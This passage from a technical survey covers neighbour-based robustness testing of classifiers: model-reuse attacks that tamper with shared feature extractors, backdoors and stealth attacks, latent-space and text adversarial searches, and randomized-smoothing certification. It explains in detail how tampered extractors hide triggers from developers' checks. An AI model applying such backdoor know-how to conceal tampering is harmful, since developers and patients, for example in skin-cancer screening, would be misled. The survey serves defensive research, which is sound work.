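where μᵢ is the feature's mean over the neighbours and σᵢ is its standard deviation, which is separate from the σ of the pixel noise. Ji and colleagues take the features with the largest scores, ignoring the sign, as the ones on which the classification rests, and call them salient. Here are two invented features on five neighbours:

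| | Values on the five neighbours | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 4.2, 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.14 | 28.3 |
| Feature B | 9, 1, 6, 2, 7 | 5.0 | 3.03 | 1.6 |

Feature B is larger on average, but it ranges from 1 to 9 across five neighbours that the network puts in the same class, so the class probably doesn't depend on B's exact value. Feature A stays near 4 across them and gets a far higher score.

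A high score is weak evidence that a feature matters. A tiny feature with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.0005 scores 40, more than A, although it may contribute almost nothing to the decision. A feature with nearly the same value for every picture would also score highly, but couldn't help tell classes apart. Ji and colleagues give some evidence against this second problem. For ten inputs to a speech recogniser, the 64 highest-scoring features mostly differed from one input to the next.

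The score also depends on the mask. Pixels with a weight of 1 are the same in every neighbour, so features computed only from them can't vary. The score therefore partly reflects how the mask divides the picture, and if the mask keeps the wrong pixels, the salient features will be wrong too.

The attacker uses the salient features to guide changes to the shared extractor, so that systems built on it misclassify the trigger. The attacker also tries to leave those systems' outputs on other inputs unchanged.

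### The skin-cancer experiment

Ji and colleagues tested the attack on systems for skin-cancer screening, speech recognition, face verification and steering. The skin-cancer system combined a new classifier with an extractor first trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs. They trained the two together on 80% of a collection of 3,239 skin images, each labelled malignant, melanocytic or epidermal. Without tampering, the system correctly classified 77.2% of the remaining images.

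The researchers chose 100 triggers from the images that the untampered system classified correctly, and drew 10 neighbours of each. With the best settings, the tampered system put 98% of the triggers and 100% of the tested neighbours into the attacker's chosen class. Its accuracy differed from the untampered system's by 0.1% on ImageNet and 0.3% on the skin images. The test included about 648 skin images, so 0.3% is roughly two images, which a developer would easily put down to chance.

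The 100% covers only neighbours of triggers that the system had already misclassified, because Ji and colleagues tested no others. This hardly matters when 98% of triggers succeeded, since the rate over all 1,000 neighbours would have been 98% even if every neighbour of the two failed triggers had also failed. But in another setting, 76% of triggers and again 100% of the tested neighbours succeeded, so the rate over all 1,000 could have been as low as 76%.

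The attack still succeeded about 96% of the time after the developer's own training had made 400 or more passes through the skin images. Ji and colleagues also tried three other designs for the added classifier, and 73% of the tampered extractors worked with all of them. An extractor that targeted ten triggers at once misled the system about all ten in 90% of trials and lowered accuracy on the skin images by 1.2%.

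If the classifier labels a malignant trigger and all ten of its neighbours "epidermal", the agreement rate is perfect, so a tester who doesn't know the true diagnosis would see nothing wrong.

### Do these neighbours keep their meaning?

Ji and colleagues' same-class test of similarity uses the network from which the extractor came. In the skin-cancer experiment, that network sorts photographs into ImageNet's classes, which include dogs, mushrooms and household objects but no skin diseases. If it labels a mole "mushroom", the search keeps whatever led to that label. The mask could then replace the mole's edge with noise, even if a dermatologist needs the edge for the diagnosis. Ji and colleagues report no test in which doctors judged the neighbours.

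The test neighbours came from the same masked-noise formula as the attacker's, so the 100% is evidence that the error survives more noise of the same kind. Ji and colleagues give natural blur as an example of what the attack should withstand, but the formula produces no blur. A second photograph of the same mole would also differ in angle and lighting.

A better-matched classifier might not solve the problem. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept only 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture, chosen to preserve a network's confidence, and masked the rest with the average colour. One network still classified 94.8% of the test pictures correctly. Four people who saw such pictures were right 19.2% of the time. Guessing gives 10%, and people usually score about 94% on whole pictures.

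Other networks did little better than the people. A second network of the same design, trained separately on whole pictures, classified 25.8% of the masked pictures correctly, and two networks of other designs reached 29.2% and 27.5%. So the pixels that were enough for one network usually weren't enough for another. On ImageNet, a network kept the label "pizza" based on pixels from the plate and the table, and "traffic light" based on pixels from the sky.

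The remaining pixels carry information about the class that people can't see. Carter and colleagues trained new networks on pictures reduced to 5% of their pixels, and these networks scored between 92% and 95% on test pictures reduced in the same way. However, a network that had seen the whole picture chose which pixels to keep, so part of that information could lie in the choice of pixels.

These pictures are more extreme than a masked-noise neighbour has to be. In the same study, people's accuracy rose steadily with the share of pixels kept, so a small α could give neighbours that anyone would recognise, though the mask search doesn't guarantee this. Running the neighbours through a separately trained classifier is an easy check, and it would have rejected most of the 5% pictures.

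### Changing the model instead of the input

The model-reuse attack, like an adversarial example, makes a system misclassify a particular input. An adversarial example does this by changing the input until it crosses the decision boundary, while the model-reuse attack changes the model so that the boundary shifts past the input. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) studies the smallest change to a network's weights that flips its answer on a fixed input, which is the counterpart of the smallest change to an input that flips a fixed network's answer.

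Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, describe the two attacks as different ways to cause the same error. Altering the input reduces fidelity, the likeness between the altered picture and the original, while altering the model reduces specificity, because the change may affect other inputs. Pang and colleagues found that attackers who combine the two need less of each than the separate attacks would suggest.

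Backdoor attacks are the best-known attacks that change both the model and its inputs. The attacker tampers with the model so that it reacts to a particular mark, such as a small logo, and later adds the mark to any input they want it to misclassify. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) points out that a backdoor attack works on any input with the mark, whereas the model-reuse attack seems to work only on a limited set of inputs.

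| | Adversarial example | Model-reuse attack | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The input | The feature extractor | The model, and later the input |
| When the attacker acts | When the system is in use | Before the developer builds the system | Both |
| Which inputs fail | The altered input | The trigger and its close copies | Any input with the mark |
| What could give the attack away | Visible changes to the picture | Errors on other inputs | Either |

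Neighbour sampling and adversarial search can both miss a model-reuse attack because they start from inputs the tester already has. A tester could draw a million neighbours of ordinary skin photographs without coming near the trigger. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021) studied this problem mathematically in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*. They suppose that a model's owner keeps a secret test set and compares the model's answers on it before and after delivery. They prove that, under stated conditions, someone able to edit the model can, with high probability, control its answer on a chosen input without changing its answers on the secret set. Good results on held-out data are therefore little protection against this kind of tampering.

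### Defences

Ji and colleagues considered adding random noise to the extractor's parameters, in the hope of disrupting the attacker's careful changes. The success rate fell slowly and the system's accuracy fell with it:

| Noise, relative to the average parameter | Attack success | Difference in accuracy on skin images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 94% | 2.3% |
| 2.5% | 88% | 7.5% |

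Using a smaller network offered no better trade-off. Removing half of the filters from the face-verification extractor made the attack less successful but also reduced the system's accuracy by 13.3%.

A digital signature can confirm that nobody has altered the file since the publisher signed it, but it doesn't protect a developer if the publisher is the attacker. Ji and colleagues note that the files are large and that converting them between number formats changes them slightly, so publishers might have to sign a separate version for each platform.

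Ji and colleagues also suggest a defence based on neighbours. If the extractor gives one picture very different features from other pictures with a similar meaning, that picture may lie close to a trigger. The choice of neighbours would matter, because the attack also makes the system misclassify noisy copies of the trigger. Comparing a trigger with these copies might reveal nothing, while comparing it with other real photographs of the same disease could expose it. The defence therefore requires a collection of photographs that covers the range of inputs the system will receive in use, which Ji and colleagues doubt that developers will have.

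Developers still depend on extractors from other people. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) notes that most users turn to pretrained vision models of uncertain origin because large ones are costly to train. *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (2024), a survey, groups tamper-detection methods by whether they examine the input, the model or the output. *BackdoorIDS* checks inputs as they arrive and flags suspicious ones by differences in the network's attention and features, without knowing the attack in advance. Other defences, developed from 2019, perturb the input and check whether the answer changes. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) instead aims to train a clean model even if the extractor or the developer's own data may be tainted.

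Most of this work is about backdoors. One common method, trigger inversion, reconstructs the mark that sets off the error, but a model-reuse attack leaves the input unchanged, so there is no mark to reconstruct. A defence that works well against backdoors may therefore miss model-reuse attacks, and developers would need to test the defence against them separately.

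## Neighbours made by rewriting and by generative models, from 2018

Generative models and rewriting programs can make changes that noise, masks and rotations can't, such as thickening one stroke of a digit, swapping the car in a street scene for a truck or rephrasing a sentence. The neighbours they produce often look like inputs that a classifier might receive in use. But these changes are also more likely than a small rotation to alter the true class, in which case a changed prediction may be correct.

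### Small steps in a generator's code

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the code, into a picture, while the other network learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. After successful training, most codes give a plausible picture, and nearby codes usually give similar pictures. Researchers call the space of all codes the latent space.

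Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched this space for neighbours. They trained a further network, the inverter, to find a code for an existing picture. If I is the inverter, G the generator and f the classifier, the search looks for

z* = the code closest to I(x) for which f(G(z*)) ≠ f(x)

and returns the picture G(z*). It needs only black-box access:

1. Encode the original picture x as I(x).
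2. Draw 5,000 random codes within a small distance r of I(x).
3. Turn each code into a picture and query the classifier.
4. If every picture keeps the original label, increase r by 0.01 and draw again. Otherwise, return the picture with a new label whose code is closest to I(x).

If the nearest change of label lies at a distance of 1, this search takes about 100 rounds and half a million queries. A second version, which starts with a wide range and repeatedly narrows it, was about four times as fast. As in other searches, the distance found is only an upper limit on the true distance.

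A small step in the code can change the pixels a lot. Suppose that thickening a stroke in an MNIST digit brightens 60 of the 784 pixels by 0.5 each. The change has an L2 length of 3.9 and an L∞ length of 0.5, which is twice the L∞ limit that Goodfellow and colleagues used for these digits. Noise with the same L2 length, spread evenly over the picture, would change every pixel by about 0.14 and look like speckle. A well-trained generator can easily thicken the stroke but will hardly ever produce the speckle, because its training pictures contained none.

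The latent space also has fewer dimensions, with 64 numbers per digit. If the decision boundary were flat in this space, a change in a random direction would typically have to be about 8 times as long as one in the best direction to cross it, compared with 28 times in pixel space. Random draws are therefore more likely to come near the worst case, though they still fall well short of it.

Zhao and colleagues tried the search on two digit classifiers, a random forest with 90.5% accuracy and a small neural network called LeNet with 98.7%. The search had to alter the digits more to change LeNet's prediction, which they took as a sign that LeNet was more robust. For one 5, dimming the vertical stroke was enough to make LeNet classify it as a 3.

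They also used photographs of churches and towers, with a classifier that was right only 71.3% of the time. The search changed the label from "church" to "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings or changing a tree into a tower. In the last case the picture does contain a tower, so the classifier may not have made a mistake.

The inverter is another source of error. G(I(x)) only approximates x, so the classifier may already give it a different prediction, as happened with some of the rebuilt flower pictures of Vlassopoulos and colleagues. A tester should therefore query the classifier with the rebuilt picture before moving its code. Otherwise, the tester may attribute a change in prediction to the move when the rebuilding caused it.

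Later methods search the latent space differently. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) uses gradient descent and reports smaller visible changes on larger pictures than an earlier GAN search. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most successful codes, and tests it on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

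*Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space* (2023) drops the usual limit on pixel changes and reports that its pictures remain highly realistic, although a realistic picture can still show the wrong class.

### Rewriting a sentence

Text has no equivalent of faint noise, because a reader can see every changed word. Researchers have rewritten texts to explain predictions, as Cai and colleagues did, and later to attack privacy. But most of the evidence on whether rewriting preserves meaning comes from work on adversarial examples.

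Some of these attacks replace single words. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, studied two of them, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. TextFooler works as follows:

1. Rank the words by their importance to the classifier's prediction.
2. For the most important word, look up substitutes in an embedding that places synonyms close together and antonyms far apart.
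3. Reject any substitute that makes the whole sentence too different from the original, according to a second network that turns sentences into vectors.
4. Make a swap and query the classifier. If the class hasn't changed, go on to the next word.

Both similarity limits use the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. TextFooler accepts a substitute word with a cosine of at least 0.5, an angle of up to 60 degrees. GeneticAttack, an evolutionary algorithm that combines and varies rewritten texts, requires at least 0.75, an angle of up to about 41 degrees.

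Other attacks paraphrase whole sentences, for example with machine translation systems. In 2018 Ribeiro and colleagues proposed semantically equivalent adversarial rules, which apply one rewriting pattern to many sentences. For example, a rule might replace "is not" with "isn't". A person can judge the rule once instead of checking every sentence it produces, though a rule that preserves the meaning of most sentences may still change the meaning of some.

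A contrast set instead tests whether a classifier changes its answer when the true label changes. An expert makes small edits to a test example to change its true label, and writes down the new label. The expert also judges whether the edited example is valid, which takes more work than running a program but doesn't depend on a similarity score.

A film review used by Morris and colleagues shows the difference. It calls the film "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", and the classifier, a version of the language model BERT, labelled it positive. TextFooler produced the second rewrite in the table, and the other two are invented examples.

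| Rewrite | True class | If the prediction becomes "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| "a gripping and surprisingly romantic ride" | Positive | The classifier has made an error |
| "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" | Unclear, perhaps negative | A reader might have changed the label too |
| "a tedious and predictably romantic ride" | Negative | The classifier is right |

The first rewrite is a valid neighbour. The second is not, although it changed BERT's prediction to "negative" and TextFooler counted this as a success. The third would suit a contrast set.

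A rewrite that keeps a passage's meaning can still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore" when a classifier sorts passages into modern and Early Modern English.

The reverse happens in an example from Zhao and colleagues, where the classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts another. The first sentence describes a man grilling, and the second says he is walking his dog. Their search turned the second into "A man is winning a race", which has a quite different meaning but arguably still contradicts the first.

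### Do the rewritten texts keep their meaning?

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), whether the changes in each text preserved its meaning. They proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid rewrite. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the rewritten text than in the original.

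GeneticAttack scored lower despite its stricter limit on single words. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler scored higher because it also checks the whole sentence. A limit on each word can't stop several small shifts in meaning from adding up. But the two attacks also ran against different classifiers and on partly different data, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of that check.

They then kept TextFooler's search but raised both similarity limits to match human judgments, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, so most of the apparent weakness depended on rewrites that the stricter limits excluded. Some of those rewrites were probably valid, since automatic similarity scores are imperfect. On a standard benchmark, scores from TextFooler's sentence network had a 0.78 correlation with human ratings.

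Real failures remained under the stricter limits. In one review that advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, changing "film" to "films" flipped the prediction.

The limits also affect comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's designers had reported that it succeeded more often than GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often, so TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from accepting looser rewrites.

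A larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), asked 378 adults to label texts as positive or negative. They correctly labelled 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the adversarial ones. People mislabelled more than a quarter of the texts produced by five of the nine attacks, while results for the other four attacks did not differ significantly from those for the originals.

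Designers of attacks have reported better results from their own checks. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), people were 2% less accurate on altered film reviews than on the originals. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021), judges correctly classified 94% of altered film reviews and 91% of altered sentence pairs. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the larger study, because the attacks differ. The film reviews in both checks come from IMDB and are usually long, so a reader can often tell the verdict even if a few words have changed.

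The wording of the question also matters, because people may call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if one changed word reverses the meaning, as Morris and colleagues point out. Asking for the label, as the 2023 study did, avoids this problem and tests whether the label stays the same, which is what a robustness test requires.

#### Why a search finds invalid neighbours

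In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people made the word substitutions themselves. When they had to preserve the sentiment and write natural text, 49% of their rewrites fooled the classifier. The sentiment stayed the same in 90% of the rewrites that did not fool the classifier, but in only 58% of those that did.

We should expect this gap from any reasonably good classifier. Suppose a program makes 100 rewrites and 10 of them reverse the true label. The classifier correctly changes its answer on 9 of those 10 and wrongly changes it on 5 of the other 90. The attack's success count would be 14, but the classifier was right in 9 of those cases. Keeping only the rewrites that changed the prediction therefore raised the share of invalid ones from 10% to 64%.

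Invalid rewrites affect sampling less, but they still distort its results. A tester who ran all 100 rewrites would report an agreement rate of 86%, although the classifier kept the correct label for 85 of the 90 valid rewrites, or 94%. People should therefore check the failures in particular, because most of the reported failures can be invalid even when most of a random sample of all neighbours is valid.

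### When the true class changes and the prediction doesn't

In the same example, one rewrite reversed the true label but the classifier kept its old answer, an error that counts as an agreement. Researchers call such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples because the classifier is too insensitive to a change that matters. Neither a search for changed predictions nor an agreement rate can find them. The clearest evidence comes from the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues, where a network with a robustness guarantee rarely changed its prediction when the alterations led people to read a different digit.

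Training on invalid neighbours could make this failure more common. Suppose a developer adds the "baffling" and "sappy" review to the training data with its original label, "positive". The classifier then learns to give those words less weight, although they are good evidence of a bad review. Morris and colleagues found that training on TextFooler's examples lowered a classifier's accuracy, while training on examples made under their stricter limits did not. This result fits that explanation, though bad grammar in TextFooler's examples could also have contributed.

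Contrast sets test for this failure directly, because an unchanged answer counts as an error. A classifier that always outputs "positive" never changes its answer on paraphrases, but it fails on every contrast example made by turning a positive review into a negative one. Using both kinds of test makes it harder for a classifier to score well by being too sensitive or too insensitive.

### Editing one feature at a time

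Newer image generators accept instructions in words, so a tester can ask for a particular change instead of moving a code in an unknown direction. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test whether a vision model still meets a written requirement after such a change. For example, a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. A model that meets this requirement on the original picture should still meet it after the tester changes the other vehicle's colour.

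Their tool, SeFaR, works in rounds:

1. An expert lists features that shouldn't matter and arranges them in trees. The vehicle in front has a type, such as truck or bus, and a colour, such as black or green. The notation borrows from a language for writing ontologies, which are formal descriptions of how concepts relate. A blank entry allows the tool to add features that nobody listed.
2. An image-editing model changes one feature, under instructions to leave the rest of the scene alone.
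3. The model under test processes the edited pictures, and SeFaR keeps those that break the requirement.
4. A vision-language model describes how each failing picture differs from its original. SeFaR groups similar descriptions and tests the most common ones in the next round.

Experts must choose the features carefully. For example, if a rule forbids passing a stopped school bus, the rule no longer applies once the bus is changed into an ordinary car.

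Mozumder and colleagues tested models for simulated driving, a NASA test rover and Mars photographs. They edited 100 pictures ten times for each feature. On average, 16.3% of the tests exposed a failure. In the test of the car in front, failures occurred in 39.7% of the pictures with a green vehicle, 10.5% of those with a truck and 25.5% of those with a green truck, so the effects of the two features are not additive. Testing with SeFaR also exposed failures with teal vehicles, a colour missing from the expert's list.

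Software made most of the validity judgments. Trained classifiers checked whether the driving and rover pictures still met the condition in the requirement, with average accuracies of 94.5% and 96.7%. For Mars, a model that answers questions about pictures checked whether big rocks were still visible. Overall, 93.4% of the edited pictures passed. Mozumder and colleagues looked at samples from the features with the lowest pass rates and concluded that the classifiers had wrongly rejected valid pictures.

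In one of the worst cases, SeFaR changed the background in scenes with a green traffic light and a clear road, and the driving model failed 63.7% of the tests. The validity check rejected 15.7% of the pictures. Even if the model failed on all of those, at least 48% of the tests would still be failures on pictures that passed the check. This bound depends on the classifier that does the checking, which also makes mistakes, but a few percent of mistakes couldn't account for so many failures.

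### Changing concepts and codes

A concept bottleneck model first predicts attributes that a person can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then uses them to choose the class. *Interpretable but Fragile?* compares such a model with a standard classifier. The paper's generator has an intermediate layer that represents concepts, so the tester can make neighbours by adding noise to the code or by switching chosen concepts on or off.

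The table shows the share of neighbours that changed the prediction for generated pictures of birds, using 200 species and 15 concepts. The tester added noise and used trained detectors to count how many concepts changed.

| Change | Concepts changed, on average | Standard classifier | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code noise up to 0.05 | 0.4 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Code noise up to 0.3 | 2.1 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
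| Code noise up to 0.8 | 4.1 | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| One concept switched | 1 | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| Five concepts switched | 5 | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Ten concepts switched | 10 | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The concept bottleneck model was slightly less stable in every row, but only the difference at five concepts was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

These rates measure sensitivity and can't be read as error rates. The study uses only pictures on which the two classifiers under test agree, and takes their shared prediction for the original picture as the reference label. Similar bird species can differ in a single marking, so switching five of 15 concepts may well produce another species or a bird that doesn't exist, and a changed prediction could then be correct.

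On RIVAL-10, a collection with ten everyday classes, the strongest code noise changed 8.4 of 18 concepts on average, but only 0.02% of the predictions. The study attributes this stability to how easy the classes are to tell apart. An overly insensitive classifier would give the same low rate, and someone would have to look at the changed pictures to rule that out.

### Letting an embedding decide

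Gupta and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm when similar inputs get different answers. They measured the similarity of pictures with DINOv2, an embedding network. As the pictures were corrupted more severely, the share that set off an alarm usually fell, although heavier corruption should make a classifier less reliable.

They suspect that heavily corrupted pictures moved so far from their originals in the embedding that the monitor no longer counted them as similar. For example, suppose 100 mildly blurred copies are all close to their originals and 10 get a different label, so the alarm rate is 10%. With more blur, the classifier might mislabel 60 of the 100, but if only 20 are still close and 4 of those have a different label, the alarm rate falls to 4%. Changes in contrast didn't follow the trend.

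A tester who uses an embedding should therefore also report how many copies passed the similarity test. The failure rate among those copies, 10% and then 20% in the example, would show that the classifier is getting worse.

### Counterfactual images

Some generated pictures look like semantic neighbours but have a different purpose. A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to change in an input to change the classifier's prediction, such as which parts of a face would turn "neutral" into "happy". Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, look for changes that are small and meaningful but visible. They call a counterfactual "valid" if it flips the prediction, whereas a neighbour is valid if it keeps the input's true class.

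| Kind of changed copy | True class | Prediction | What a tester can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled semantic neighbour | Meant to stay the same | Free to vary | How often the classifier fails nearby |
| Adversarial example | Meant to stay the same | Changed by a search | Whether a failure exists within the limit |
| Contrast example | Changed on purpose | Free to vary | Whether the classifier notices a change that matters |
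| Counterfactual explanation | May change | Changed by a search | Which changes the classifier responds to |

Counterfactuals should not count as robustness failures, because the method edits the image until the prediction flips, and a face that now smiles should get a new label.

Qiao and colleagues make their pictures by using PGD, the gradient attack described earlier, to push an image towards a chosen class. A diffusion model, which produces pictures by removing noise step by step, filters out the meaningless speckle that such an attack normally adds. A penalty discourages changes to features that correlate with the class but don't cause it. For instance, to turn "stop" into "go", the method should change the wording on a traffic sign but not its shape.

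This makes the pictures more sensible to a person but can hide a flaw in the classifier. The wolf classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues relied on snow, and a counterfactual that removed the snow would have revealed that reliance. A method that avoids changing the background might alter the animal instead and wrongly suggest that the classifier relied on the animal.

"Counterfactual" also has a causal meaning, which doesn't involve fooling a classifier. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) generate pictures of how a person would look with a different age, hairstyle or expression. Their method infers the details specific to the original picture, changes the chosen attribute and generates the picture again with those details held fixed. They use trained predictors to check whether the attribute changed as requested, and a measure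 of visual similarity to check whether the person's identity was preserved.

Whether such a picture is a semantic neighbour depends on the classifier under test. A new hairstyle should leave the label unchanged for a classifier that detects smiles, but not for one that sorts people by hairstyle.

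## Voting over noisy copies to certify a prediction or detect an attack, from 2019

The methods so far use neighbours to study a classifier's answer, but a developer can also use them to choose it. The developer makes many noisy copies of each incoming picture, runs the classifier on all of them and reports the class with the most votes. If the noise is Gaussian, the size of the majority gives a distance within which no change to the picture can alter the winning class. The way the classifier's scores respond to noise can also reveal that someone has tampered with the picture or the model.

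### Voting inside a box

In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) first used the Carlini–Wagner attack to make adversarial versions of a handwritten 0, one for each wrong digit. Around each version they drew 10,000 random points, moving every pixel by up to 0.3. For most of the versions, the network labelled the majority of these points 0. Cao and Gong concluded that the adversarial versions lay just across the decision boundary, with the correct class filling most of the space around them.

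Cao and Gong's region-based classifier takes a majority vote over 1,000 points drawn uniformly from such a box. A box that is too small hardly reaches back across the class boundary, while one that is too large includes points from wrong classes even around unaltered pictures. They widened the box until accuracy on unaltered pictures began to fall, which gave a limit of 0.3 per pixel value for MNIST and 0.02 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered test pictures stayed at 99.4% for MNIST and 90.1% for CIFAR-10.

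The vote cut the success rate of one version of the Carlini–Wagner attack from 100% to 0.2% on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10. But that attack looks for the smallest change that fools the original network, so its pictures land just past the boundary. When Cao and Gong set it to go further, it again succeeded every time, with about 70% more noise on MNIST and 100% more on CIFAR-10. An attacker who chose the smallest sufficient setting for each picture needed only 32% and 44% more. Some of the altered digits had changed their true class or become hard to read, so these success rates are somewhat too high. Even so, the vote only forced attackers to add more noise, and nobody could say how small a change had to be for an attack to be certain to fail.

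### From a majority to a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, supplied such a limit for votes over Gaussian noise. Two other groups had already proved guarantees for this kind of vote, but with smaller distances than necessary. If f is the original classifier and ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, the voting classifier is

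g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c)

Suppose the winning class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class has at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every changed picture within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The developer usually estimates only p_A and sets p_B to 1 − p_A, the highest probability any other class could have. The radius is then R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

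This is the flat-boundary formula of Ford and colleagues, with 1 − p_A as the failure rate. For the voting classifier, it gives a guaranteed minimum distance even if the original classifier's boundary is curved.

Suppose there are two classes and an attacker moves the picture by δ. The cloud of noisy copies also moves by δ but keeps its shape. We know only that f puts at least a share p_A of the old cloud in the winning class. The attacker gains most if the points f assigns to the other class lie where the new cloud is densest relative to the old one. For Gaussian clouds, the ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst possible classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ and assigns every point beyond it to the other class.

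That boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the original picture, or the winner's share would not be p_A. After the move, the winner's share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Any other boundary costs the winner fewer votes. For example, with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9931, the boundary is 1.23 away. A change of length 0.6 reduces the winner's share to about 90% at worst, so the answer stands.

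Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone. For any change longer than R, there is a classifier with the same vote shares around the original picture but a different winning class after the change.

### How many votes a radius needs

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the developer has to estimate it from samples:

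1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and note the most common class.
2. Classify a much larger fresh set and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit for p_A from the count.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, return no answer.

The fresh set matters because a class may have won the first round by chance, and counting those votes again would overstate its share.

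If all n copies in the second set receive the same label, the lower limit on p_A at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). With 1,000 unanimous votes, this limit is 0.9931. For σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then 0.5 × 2.46, or about 1.23. The table gives the radius for other numbers of unanimous votes.

| Unanimous votes | Lower limit for p_A | Radius with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
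| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

The number of noisy copies therefore limits the radius that can be certified. A classifier that labels every picture "bird" has an infinite true radius, but 1,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 1.23. Each tenfold increase in the number of copies raises this limit by less than the one before. If just 10 of the 1,000 copies are assigned to other classes, the certified radius falls to about 0.99.

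The certificate covers the vote, not the original classifier. Suppose again that the original classifier is wrong only inside a tiny ball close to the picture. Noisy copies almost never land in the ball, so the vote is unanimous and correct, even for a picture at the centre of the ball, where the original classifier is wrong. A developer who certifies the vote but deploys the original classifier to save time has no guarantee.

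A well-chosen change within the certified radius can still stop the deployed system from answering. The guarantee applies to the majority over infinitely many noisy copies, and the change can bring that majority close to 50%. A vote over a finite number of copies then can't identify the winner with confidence. On ordinary ImageNet pictures with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' system returned no answer 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

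### What the radius costs

Ordinary networks do badly on very noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on pictures with the same level of noise as those used in the vote. A larger σ allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. The table shows their results on ImageNet with 100,000 copies per picture, using the best of their noise levels for each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the vote classifies correctly with at least the stated radius.

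| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

The method was the only certified defence that had worked on full-size ImageNet pictures, and it places no conditions on the network's design or size. But the radii are small. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a barely visible shift of 4/255 in each of them has an L2 length of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table.

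Certification took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture and 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture. A plain vote over 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, so a developer can certify a test set in advance and use the faster vote in operation. The certified accuracy then describes the test set, and each new picture gets a prediction without a certified radius.

### Certifying blur and rotation

The argument also works with noise that isn't Gaussian. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes a general form, in which the guarantee depends on how much the distribution of copies around the original input differs from the distribution around the altered one. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) used noise suited to each transformation to certify predictions against transformations, many of which change pixel values by far more than the radii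 above allow.

Blur is one of the easier cases because blurring a picture by α and then by β gives the same result as blurring it once by α + β, if we measure each amount by the squared width of the blur. If the developer takes the vote over randomly blurred copies, an attacker who has already blurred the picture by α only shifts the distribution of blur amounts by α, much as a pixel change shifts the noise distribution.

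If the random amounts follow an exponential distribution with mean λ, the shift makes any given amount at most e^(α/λ) times as likely. The failing share can grow by no more than the same factor, so the winner keeps its majority as long as

(1 − p_A) · e^(α/λ) < ½

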